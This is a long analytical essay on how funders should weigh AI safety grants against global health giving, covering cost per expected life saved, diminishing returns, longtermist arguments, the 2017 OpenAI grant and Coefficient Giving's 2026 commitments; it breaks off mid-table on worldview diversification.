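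The largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a non-profit started in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution is looking for stronger reasons to believe that an AI system will behave well in situations nobody can test. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and plans to use AI to automate much of the work. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and says that all its research bets could fail.

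This is a reasonable use of early money if AI can now do useful research, since a team that starts in 2026 can use each new model as it arrives. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time. It also expects to compete with other new groups for the few experienced researchers, and does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. If it mostly attracts people who would otherwise do equally good safety work elsewhere, $160 million will buy much less extra research than its size suggests.

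Only $108 million of the grant is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. These conditions protect the funder if Resolution can't use the money, but not if it grows as planned and its research turns out to be poor. A condition based on an outside review of the research would cover that case, though good theoretical work can take years to show results.

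### The cost of haste and the value of reserves

Funders have more reason to decide quickly, and accept more mistakes, if transformative AI will arrive soon. Suppose half of a funder's quickly approved projects succeed, six more months of investigation would raise that to 60%, and a successful project does the same amount of good in every year before AI arrives. If AI arrives in three years, the two approaches do equally well, because 0.5 × 3 = 0.6 × 2.5. If it arrives in ten years, the careful approach does 14% more good. Six extra months would be a very long investigation for most grants, so this example probably overstates how much good is lost by waiting.

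Spending quickly can also leave organisations with costs they can't sustain. A group that doubles its staff in expectation of new donors may have to lay people off if those donors don't appear. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come from Anthropic's shareholders. He wrote in his letter that expecting recent AI progress to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles. If there is a bubble and it bursts, many of the field's donors will lose money at the same time.

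A reserve would let a funder rescue the best of these organisations, hire people whom others had dismissed, or act on evidence that nobody has yet. Saving can make sense even for someone who expects the critical period soon. If they expect the decisive year to be 2030, for example, they may well want cash then. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on...* tentatively recommends spending at current margins, but it considers the case for saving slightly stronger for people focused on the near future than for patient people.

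Making grants faster conflicts only partly with keeping reserves, because a grant can pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. If Coefficient Giving pays such grants in advance, the organisations can keep their staff through a crash. A promise to pay in instalments protects them less, because the donor may no longer have the money when a payment is due.

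## What an extra dollar spent on AI risk buys

However soon a funder plans to spend its money, a grant for AI safety is worth making only if it does more good than the same money would do elsewhere. The most direct comparison is with charities that save lives:

expected lives saved = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the money removes × lives at stake

Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives the cost per expected life saved. The money will most likely save nobody, but it has a small chance of saving billions of people.

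### The basic estimate

Suppose a funder spends $1 billion, and a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The table shows the calculation for an optimistic case and a pessimistic one.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share of it that $1 billion removes | One hundredth | One thousandth |
| Expected lives saved | 4.1 million | 8,200 |
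| Cost per expected life | $244 | $122,000 |

The 5% matches the median answer in the large survey of AI researchers, while 0.1% is somewhat below the superforecasters' median for extinction.

GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates what it cost to save a life through four programmes it funded from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination in Nigeria, and $5,500 for malaria nets. Saving a life through spending on AI risk is at least 14 times cheaper than through any of these programmes under the optimistic estimate, and at least 22 times more expensive under the pessimistic one.

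At $4,500 a life, $1 billion would save about 222,000 people. To match that, the same money spent on AI has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.0027 percentage points, or about 1 in 37,000. The smaller the risk, the larger the share of it the money has to remove:

| Chance of catastrophe | Share that $1 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.054% |
| 1% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% |

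GiveWell's figures are averages, and the next dollar usually buys less. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective. If the vaccination programme follows the same pattern, saving one more life there would cost about $9,000, and AI spending would have to remove only half as much risk to break even.

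Other adjustments favour GiveWell's charities. Some disasters that forecasters call existential would leave most people alive. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the optimistic figure would rise from $244 to $2,440. GiveWell's programmes also mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average victim of a global catastrophe, though this probably changes the comparison by less than a factor of two.

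### How much risk the money removes

The least supported number in the calculation is the share of the risk that a given sum removes. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about the chance of catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much spending reduces it.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They call this figure conservative, but it is their own judgement. The experts in the Delphi study expected new safeguards to nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the study did not specify those safeguards or estimate their cost.

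*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between safety research, research on more capable models, and paying customers. Safety research starts with 5%. Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety research, so customers lose about two months' worth of service during an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. In the model, this reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%.

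In both cases, the extra research roughly halves the total hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). That chance falls by a third in the first case and by more than two fifths in the second. Halving the hazard cuts the chance by less than half because, when the danger is very high, a company that avoids disaster one month may well cause it the next.

Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from risk judgements. They depend on an assumption about how well safety research works, which is what a funder wants to find out. They also apply to a company redirecting its own computing power under a regulator's orders, and a philanthropist doesn't control that computing power.

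A funder can make a somewhat better guess at the share of the risk its money would remove by splitting that share into questions it can partly check. Suppose a $1 billion research programme has a 20% chance of producing a method that works, leading developers have a 50% chance of adopting it, the method would then remove 5% of the risk, and there is a 40% chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. The programme's expected effect is to remove 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2% of the risk. If the risk is 5%, each expected life saved costs about $1,220.

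These numbers are invented too, but the funder can later see whether the method passed its tests and which companies use it. Researchers there can say whether they were already working on something similar. The 5% is the hardest number to check, because the funder would need to know what would have caused the disaster.

### Diminishing returns

The next billion dollars will probably remove less risk than the last. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours usually assumes, then:

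share removed = k × log₂(new total ÷ old total)

Here k is the share that one doubling removes. If k is 1% and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, an extra $1 billion has these effects:

| Already spent | Share removed | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1.6% | $154 |
| $1 billion | 1% | $244 |
| $10 billion | 0.14% | $1,770 |
| $100 billion | 0.014% | $17,000 |

Once total spending on AI risk passes about $27 billion, the next dollar does less good than a dollar given to the vaccination programme, which saves a life for $4,500. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the threshold falls to about $530 million. Coefficient Giving alone was on course to commit more than that to AI safety in 2026, so for a funder with these beliefs the best opportunities may already be gone.

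The answer also depends on whether the total includes AI companies' own spending on safety. For work that companies neglect, such as independent testing, the returns to extra spending may have diminished little so far.

No field's returns can follow a logarithmic curve at every level of spending, because the curve implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable. Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve avoids this problem.

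### What a whole society should pay

Governments can justify paying far more than donors do to save a life. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, even the pessimistic estimate of $122,000 per life is well worth paying, but a donor who could save a child for $4,500 should do that instead.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the government's figure to AI. To someone who values their life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

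Jones's model rests on four main assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, which happens in ten years or not at all.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk.
- Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and another year's GDP would remove half of what is left.
- Only people alive today count.

After a society has spent G years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is therefore 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G. Unlike the logarithmic curve, this one has a floor that money can't get below. Society chooses how much to spend by weighing lost consumption against a better chance of survival. Jones finds that it should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

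| Change | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

When spending is very effective, the best budget is smaller because society can remove most of the risk for less money. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mainly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. If the other baseline assumptions hold but the risk is only 0.1%, the best budget is zero.

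These budgets look too large even on Jones's own assumptions. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person. That would reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which works out to about $27 million per life saved in expectation, but Jones values a life at $10 million. He seems to have compared the full value of a life with one year of spending, although people would have to pay for ten years.

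With that corrected, even the first dollars spent would save lives at an expected cost of about $16 million each if the risk is 1%, as Jones assumes. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 1.6%. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, the initial cost falls to about $3 million per expected life saved, so heavy public spending would still be worthwhile.

In the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

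Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even the low risk suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which they represent as 1%. This is the value of complete safety, because the payment in their comparison guarantees a good outcome, whereas real programmes remove only part of the risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that also depends on how much risk the available programmes would remove.

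Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Like Jones's argument, theirs doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations.

### Counting future generations

Greaves and MacAskill think most of what is at stake lies in the future, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. Their most cautious estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to come, about as many as would live over the next million years at today's population. Replacing 8.2 billion with that number in the pessimistic case cuts the cost per expected life from $122,000 to $10. Their main estimate of the number of future people is ten billion times larger.

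Someone who believes it is no loss if a person never comes into existence can reject this argument at the start. Thorstad's objections don't depend on that belief. His first is that surviving AI would not make humanity safe for ever. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, because humanity can expect about 1/r centuries in total. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

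(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

On these assumptions, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 1% of one century of human life, whether the risk is 5% or 50%. People who think extinction is very likely often believe this makes prevention more valuable, but it also means that whatever they save will probably not last long.

At today's population, a century contains about 11 billion lives. If AI is the only risk, the $1 billion in the optimistic case therefore saves about 110 million lives in expectation, at about $9 each. That is 27 times as many as if we count only people alive today, but about 1/450 as many as if we count 100 trillion future people. Thorstad's objection therefore eliminates most of the value in the 100 trillion estimate, but still leaves a reason to care about future generations.

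Longtermists reply that this century may be unusually dangerous, and that the risk could fall sharply afterwards if trustworthy AI helped to prevent later disasters. It would have to fall a long way, to an average of around 0.01% a century, for humanity to last about a million years.

Thorstad also thinks the population estimates are too high, because they tend to assume that people will fill whatever space they can reach. Birth rates have been falling. If each generation were 20% smaller than the last, all future generations together would be only four times as large as the present one. Settling other planets or creating digital minds could change this, but both are speculative.

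Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), asks how long the effects of an action can last. A civilisation saved from AI might later fall to something else, and one ruined by AI might recover. If an event that erases the difference has a 1% chance of happening each year, the effect lasts 100 years on average. If the chance is 0.001%, it lasts 100,000 years. Nobody has enough experience to tell these rates apart. Tarsney finds that the longtermist argument can still succeed on expected value, but much of that value may come from small probabilities that civilisation will last extremely long and spread through space.

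Philosophers disagree about whether to base decisions on such small probabilities. Maximising expected value means preferring a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people to saving 900 people for certain, which many find absurd. Defenders answer that most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success if success would do vastly more good. Enough of these trades lead from a certain benefit to a remote chance of an enormous one, and it is hard to say which trade was the mistake.

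If we ignore any probability below a threshold, as some critics would, then whether the spending seems worthwhile depends on how it is divided among donors. In the optimistic case, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, which few people would ignore. But a single donor's $10,000 lowers it by only 1 in 200 million. With a threshold of one in a million, each of 100,000 such donors would have reason to keep the money, even though together they could buy the whole reduction.

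Shulman and Thornley also argue that democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument to guide policy, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. A funder who accepts the optimistic estimate doesn't need the longtermist argument, because $244 per life is already cheaper than GiveWell's charities. Funders whose estimates are closer to the pessimistic case do need it, so their choice depends on the numbers that Thorstad and Tarsney dispute.

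### Spending that makes matters worse

Money spent on AI safety can also do harm, which the calculations so far leave out. Safety research can show companies how to build more capable systems, and alarming publicity can convince a government that it has to win the AI race. In 2016 Karnofsky warned that in this cause it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good".

Slowing AI down can also increase risk as well as reduce it. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each increase in capability and some from each month that people spend with systems at a given level. Slower progress adds to the second kind of danger, but gives safety research more time to reduce both.

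Suppose the $1 billion in the optimistic case has a 70% chance of lowering the risk as planned and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the original estimate. It falls from 4.1 million lives to 1.64 million, and the cost per life rises from $244 to $610. With the same odds, the cost per life in the pessimistic case rises from $122,000 to $305,000.

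In the optimistic case, AI spending still does more good than the vaccination programme unless the chance of harm as large as the benefit is above about 47%. But the harm may be larger than the benefit. If it is twice as large, a 30% chance of it raises the cost to $2,440 per expected life saved. If it is three times as large, the spending loses more lives than it saves on average at the same 30% chance.

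### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. He and another director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks.

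Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant did not discuss whether it might speed up AI development. It did disclose that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties made it more important to get an outside opinion, though they don't show that the decision was wrong.

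The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had become a credible close competitor to DeepMind, and that an arms race would make DeepMind more dangerous. It added that OpenAI's published results would help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

Karnofsky later defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably took the risks more seriously than the company that would otherwise have been in its place. He also thought the board seat had been valuable early on. This defense is reasonable if a similar company would have appeared at about the same time, but much weaker if OpenAI's success brought the race forward by several years.

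Open Philanthropy's money may have made little difference either way, because OpenAI had other backers and could have raised more from them or looked for investors sooner. Open Philanthropy's endorsement could have mattered more, by encouraging people worried about AI to work at OpenAI, where some would have made its systems safer and others more capable.

The influence Open Philanthropy gained proved fragile. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

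The vaccination programme could have saved about 6,700 people with $30 million. If the grant changed the chance of human extinction by just one in a million, the expected effect was 8,200 lives saved or lost. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether the grant raised or lowered the risk, and the public evidence does not establish which it did.

Financial interests can bias that judgement. According to Forbes India, Tuna, Moskovitz and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI, but Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved that stake, later worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

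A funder can reduce the risk that a grant backfires by favouring work that does not require an AI company to grow, such as isolating agents during tests or screening orders for synthetic DNA. It can also pay critics to look for possible harm before it approves a large grant. Open Philanthropy planned to review each year whether its partnership with OpenAI had changed what the company did. If it had also asked whether the grant had helped OpenAI move faster, it could have tested the critics' main objection in time to act on the answer.

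## What the prospect of transformative AI does to other causes

Anyone who compares AI grants with malaria nets by the cost of saving a life is assuming that nets will keep doing as much good as they do now. Some people who expect transformative AI within a few years doubt this. If they are right, AI grants come out ahead almost by default, because the alternatives have lost most of their value.

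Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, distinguishes three arguments for this view:

- Aligned AI will solve the problems that other causes work on.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone, or do something comparably bad, and so make those problems irrelevant.
- AI will change the world so much that today's plans become obsolete, so people should save their resources and plan again afterwards.

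All of these arguments rest on the premise that nothing people do now will matter for long unless it changes how the arrival of AI goes. They imply that work on anything else is close to useless, which is a much stronger claim than that AI deserves a larger share of the money.

### Whether AI will solve the problems anyway

An AI system that ends malaria in 2032 can't help a child who dies of it in 2027. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024 (cited in Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). At that rate, about three million people would die of malaria during a five-year wait.

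Many problems also persist for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. More than four million young children die in poorer countries every year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) calculates that seven in eight of them would survive if death rates there matched those in rich countries, which rely on existing medicines and clinics. Effective HIV drugs exist too, but GiveWell has had to fill gaps in treatment since governments cut foreign aid.

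Transformative AI might supply the money as well as the inventions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invites work on global health in a world that AI has transformed, suggests that explosive economic growth could make it technically possible to end poverty quickly. But nothing guarantees that the poor would get a share of the gains, and someone would still have to persuade governments to provide it.

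Rethink Priorities suggests asking what it would take to solve a problem, and whether people on the other side will use AI too. No industry defends malaria, so AI should mostly help fight it. Meat companies, however, can use AI to make factory farming cheaper. An AI system that faithfully did what most people want might help them, since most people buy factory-farmed meat.

AI might instead make meat grown from cells so cheap that factory farms close. Companies could perhaps build the production plants within a couple of years, once they had an efficient process and plenty of investment. It is harder to predict whether people would eat the meat and legislators would allow it. A very low price could change eating habits quickly, but that prospect is too uncertain to justify ending campaigns for hens that are in cages now.

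Rethink Priorities also objects that the argument applies to AI safety itself, because an AI system able to solve everything else could solve that too. This objection is weaker than the others. The first very capable systems have to be trustworthy before anyone can safely hand them the remaining problems, whereas malaria can be solved afterwards, although people would die of it in the meantime.

### Whether a catastrophe would make them irrelevant

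If AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, there is still a 95% chance that other causes will matter. Nuclear war would also make most present work pointless, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. Only a very high estimate of the risk, such as Soares's 77%, removes most of the value of other causes.

Even then, benefits that arrive before the catastrophe count. Suppose a bed net saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and that its arrival has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The child can still expect to live about 55 more years. If its arrival were certain to kill everyone, the child could expect fewer than ten more years. That would be a terrible loss, but the remaining years would still be worth something to the child.

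### Whether to wait until the upheaval is over

Forecasts of total upheaval have been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed the world enormously, but older tools such as diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered.

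Waiting also has drawbacks. A charity that stops work for five years loses the people who know how to do it, and it may not be able to hire them back when it has a new plan. Some knowledge will keep its value. Research into what makes a hen suffer, for example, should still hold after AI has changed the poultry industry.

Deep uncertainty is not by itself a reason to wait. If AI is as likely to double the value of a programme as to wipe it out, the programme's expected value is unchanged. Work on AI faces the same uncertainty, since a law written for today's models may not fit those of 2030. The uncertainty is, however, a good reason to be suspicious of any plan whose benefits would come only decades from now.

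### What a delay costs

A simple formula shows how much that suspicion should count. If there is a constant yearly chance h that a transformation voids all later benefits, a benefit that is t years away keeps this share of its value:

share kept = (1 − h)^t

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a benefit two years away keeps 0.9² = 81% of its value, and one twenty years away keeps 12%. The 10% is illustrative, but it puts the median arrival about six and a half years away, close to the Metaculus median in July 2026 for a "general AI system". Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 40% chance by 2050, or roughly 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit twenty years away keeps 67% of its value.

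Most programmes produce benefits over a period of time. The table uses invented but plausible periods, spreads the benefits evenly over them, and counts the full benefit of preventing a death at the time it is prevented.

| Programme | When the benefits arrive | Share kept at 10% a year | Share kept at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Years 0 to 3 | 86% | 97% |
| A company's pledge to stop caging hens | Years 2 to 12 | 50% | 87% |
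| A reform that speeds up economic growth | Years 5 to 35 | 18% | 68% |
| Cutting carbon emissions | Years 0 to 100 | 9% | 43% |
| Schooling that raises adult earnings | Years 10 to 50 | 8% | 56% |

These differences can change the ranking of causes that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that, without AI, a dollar spent on schooling would do three times as much good as a dollar spent on nets. At 2% a year, schooling is still ahead, 1.68 to 0.97, but at 10%, nets are ahead, 0.86 to 0.24. So even a donor who will never give to AI safety has a reason to care about when transformative AI arrives.

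The formula discounts slow programmes heavily because it assumes that a transformation eliminates all later benefits. If it eliminated only half, a benefit twenty years away would keep 56% of its value at a 10% yearly chance of transformation, not 12%. Schooling might help people adapt to new kinds of work, or it might lose its effect on pay if AI does most office jobs. Programmes can also have quick benefits that the table leaves out. Closing a coal plant cleans the air at once, and children may eat better because they go to school.

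### Causes that gain value

Pandemic preparedness becomes more valuable because AI may make attacks more likely. Suppose 1% of would-be attackers know how to make a dangerous pathogen, and half of those can get the DNA they need, so 0.5% succeed. If screening DNA orders halves the number who can get the DNA, only 0.25% succeed. If AI raised the share with the knowledge to 10%, the same screening would cut the success rate from 5% to 2.5% and stop ten times as many attacks. The 2025 trial with novices gives little evidence of so large a rise, but even a small one makes screening more valuable. A vaccine programme that needs twenty years to deliver would still lose value because of the delay, so the increase in value is mainly for defences that can be ready soon.

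Work on other causes becomes more valuable if AI locks in present arrangements, as Forethought warns it could do with treaties and constitutions. AI would then prolong the effects of that work, whereas the formula assumes that a transformation ends them. Suppose a campaign for farm animals produces ten years of better treatment, and also has a 2% chance of changing a rule that AI then helps to preserve for 1,000 years. The second effect is worth 20 years in expectation, twice as much as the first. Efforts to protect democratic institutions could gain in the same way.

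Almost any cause can claim this kind of benefit, and nobody can check the 2%. A campaigner should at least be able to name the rule in question, explain why AI would preserve it, and show that the campaign could change it in time. Persuading an AI company to consider animals when it trains its models comes closer to passing this test than a general hope that culture will become kinder.

AI could also change which obstacles matter most within a cause. If it speeds up drug discovery much more than drug testing, poor countries will need places to run clinical trials and regulators who can judge the results. Coefficient Giving suggests health funders might give less to work that AI will speed up and more to such bottlenecks. It also worries that AI could take over call-centre and software work, which some poor countries have relied on to grow, and reduce the wages their governments tax. Preparing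 those tax systems may be worth more than a conventional growth reform, even though both count as economic development.

Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million through this call for proposals. It acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth does not focus on the possibility of transformative AI.

### Useful work may still not be the best work

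A donor could accept all these replies and still give everything to AI work. Rethink Priorities argued that the prospect of transformative AI does not undercut the case for other causes, but left open whether AI work matters more. Critics answered that the main argument for prioritizing AI was always that more is at stake, which can be true even if bed nets remain useful.

The critics' logic is right, and the figures for nets support it. If nets keep 86% of their value, the cost of saving a life with them rises from $5,500 to about $6,400. That is still far above the optimistic estimate for AI spending and far below the pessimistic one, so the discount doesn't change which option looks better under either estimate. For a donor choosing between nets and AI, the uncertainty in the AI estimate matters more than the discount. The discount could change the comparison for schooling and climate,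 because they lose more than 90% of their value at 10% a year.

People who already work on a cause may ask whether their project still has some value, which is easier than asking whether it is still among the best uses of money. They find that it does, make a few adjustments and carry on. But it would be surprising if the best uses of money were much the same whether transformative AI was five years away or fifty. Funders of AI work can make the same mistake by treating a project as important because its subject is important.

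### A billion dollars for GiveWell

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the programmes GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. AI was one of its reasons for giving more to global health.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) justifies the increase mainly by the money it expects later, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If many donors will soon be paying for nets and vaccines, saving a life will cost more then than it does now. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to grow in time to use the later money, as it does with its AI grants. In Slovenia, Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* reports that the cost of saving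 a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. At those prices, $1 billion would save 200,000 children now or about 67,000 later.

AI progress was a "secondary factor" in the decision to increase global health spending. Coefficient Giving generally expects that transformative AI, if people navigate it safely, would make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. It therefore wants to spend a fixed global health budget sooner. This reasoning accepts much of the claim that AI will solve problems like malaria, but treats it as a reason to give now rather than hold back. If the need is likely to shrink, the money does the most good now. The reasoning works best for money already set aside for global health. A donor free to choose any cause could accept all of it and still prefer AI. Berger and his colleague Otis Reid both supported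 the increase, although they had different AI timelines.

Coefficient Giving also lowered its standard for global health grants, which must now save a year of healthy life for about $100 instead of about $50. GiveWell had already cut its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, which it estimated might allow around $90 million in extra grants in 2026.

Some people thought the money should have gone elsewhere. Dalva argued on an online forum for effective altruists that the decision was bad because donations to AI, biosecurity, US democracy and some new technologies would have a much higher expected return over ten years. Dalva became much less opposed on hearing that Coefficient Giving was expanding its other programmes too. That concession is reasonable if those programmes can't use more money well. If they can, the $1 billion could still go to them instead, even if nobody cut their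 budgets to fund the decision.

Other critics doubted that GiveWell could spend so much so soon. GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell 2026). By July 2026 it had committed over $400 million for the year and thought the total might reach $1 billion. Reid reports that by the end of November 2026 Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth about $373 million. A funder hurrying because of AI should judge itself by deliveries, since a commitment to buy nets doesn't protect anyone from malaria until the nets arrive.

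The expected wave of donations might not come. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes its size as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that for global health. If each turned out half as large as expected, the total would be an eighth of what was expected. The Next Web objects that the money comes from the same handful of companies, whether through founders, employees or company budgets.

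A crash in AI shares would be particularly bad for global health, because malaria would remain a problem but there would be less money to fight it. Coefficient Giving accepts this risk, partly because it thinks future funding is as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero.

In July Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. Four months later it committed another $3.5 billion, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. The new money includes $2 billion that GiveWell will grant to malaria programmes, partly through the Global Fund, their largest international funder. Reid says the reasoning is largely the same as in July, but that the main reason for giving more is that Tuna and Moskovitz want to spend faster. He doesn't mention AI when he explains the faster pace. The donors might have made these commitments even if they didn't expect short timelines,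 so the commitments are weak evidence about what short timelines imply for global health.

### Shares in AI companies for malaria nets

Coefficient Giving also invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 it said it would normally donate any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. In August it had made its largest grant ever to the same charity, providing $212 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while GiveWell provided another $64 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

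Coefficient Giving is donating the shares to stay independent. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving wants its AI policy work to remain credible, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in companies it funds. The donation therefore does not show that Coefficient Giving thinks the next dollar does more good against malaria than against AI risk.

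Giving the shares away removes the most obvious part of the conflict of interest, but perhaps not all of it. If the shares eventually paid for $100 million of malaria nets that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have bought, Coefficient Giving would have $100 million more for other purposes, so it would still gain when the companies did well. It could avoid this by promising not to reduce its own malaria grants in response.

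The timing of the gift is also awkward. The shares will probably be worth most if AI companies flourish. In that case, other newly rich donors may also be buying nets, and, according to Coefficient Giving, a richer world may need less help. If there is a 10% chance each year of a transformation that voids later benefits, nets bought seven years from now have only about half the expected value of nets bought today. The Against Malaria Foundation warns that the gift will produce no cash for some time, and that the foundation needs donations today as much as ever.

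## Dividing a budget when experts and values disagree

A donor who ranks causes by expected value per dollar has no reason to fund the second-ranked cause until the best projects in the first run out of room for more money. If a dollar spent on AI safety saves ten times as many lives as a dollar spent on malaria nets, each dollar moved from nets to AI safety saves more lives until that point. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns and a 5% risk of catastrophe, reaching it took about $27 billion.

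Even a donor with a large budget may fund only similar causes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor who values future generations and simply maximises expected value. With $10 million to give, the donor should put all of it into Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. With $100 million, the donor should give $40 million to nuclear safety instead, because returns at Sentinel Bio have diminished, but should still give nothing to GiveWell.

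Many funders refuse to follow such a ranking. Rethink Priorities argues that giving everything to one cause requires extreme confidence about how much animals matter, what the work achieves and how much risk to accept. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe alone differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

But uncertainty alone is not a reason to split the money, because expected value already accounts for it. A doner who is unsure whether a project will work can average over the possibilities and still give everything to the project with the highest average. Anyone who argues for splitting has to show that something is wrong with the averaging.

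### One hundred dollars and two worldviews

Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several plausible sets of values and beliefs instead of following only the favoured one. Coefficient Giving does this, funding both malaria nets and AI safety from largely the same fortune.

Suppose a donor has $100 to spend on bed nets or AI safety research. She gives 60% credence (her degree of belief) to a near-term view, which holds that only people alive today count and that safety research rarely works. She gives the other 40% to a long-term view, which holds that future generations count too and that the research is more likely to work. The table shows invented figures for how much good each dollar does.

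| | Near-term view (60%) | Long-term view (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety | 0.1 | 50 | 20.06 |

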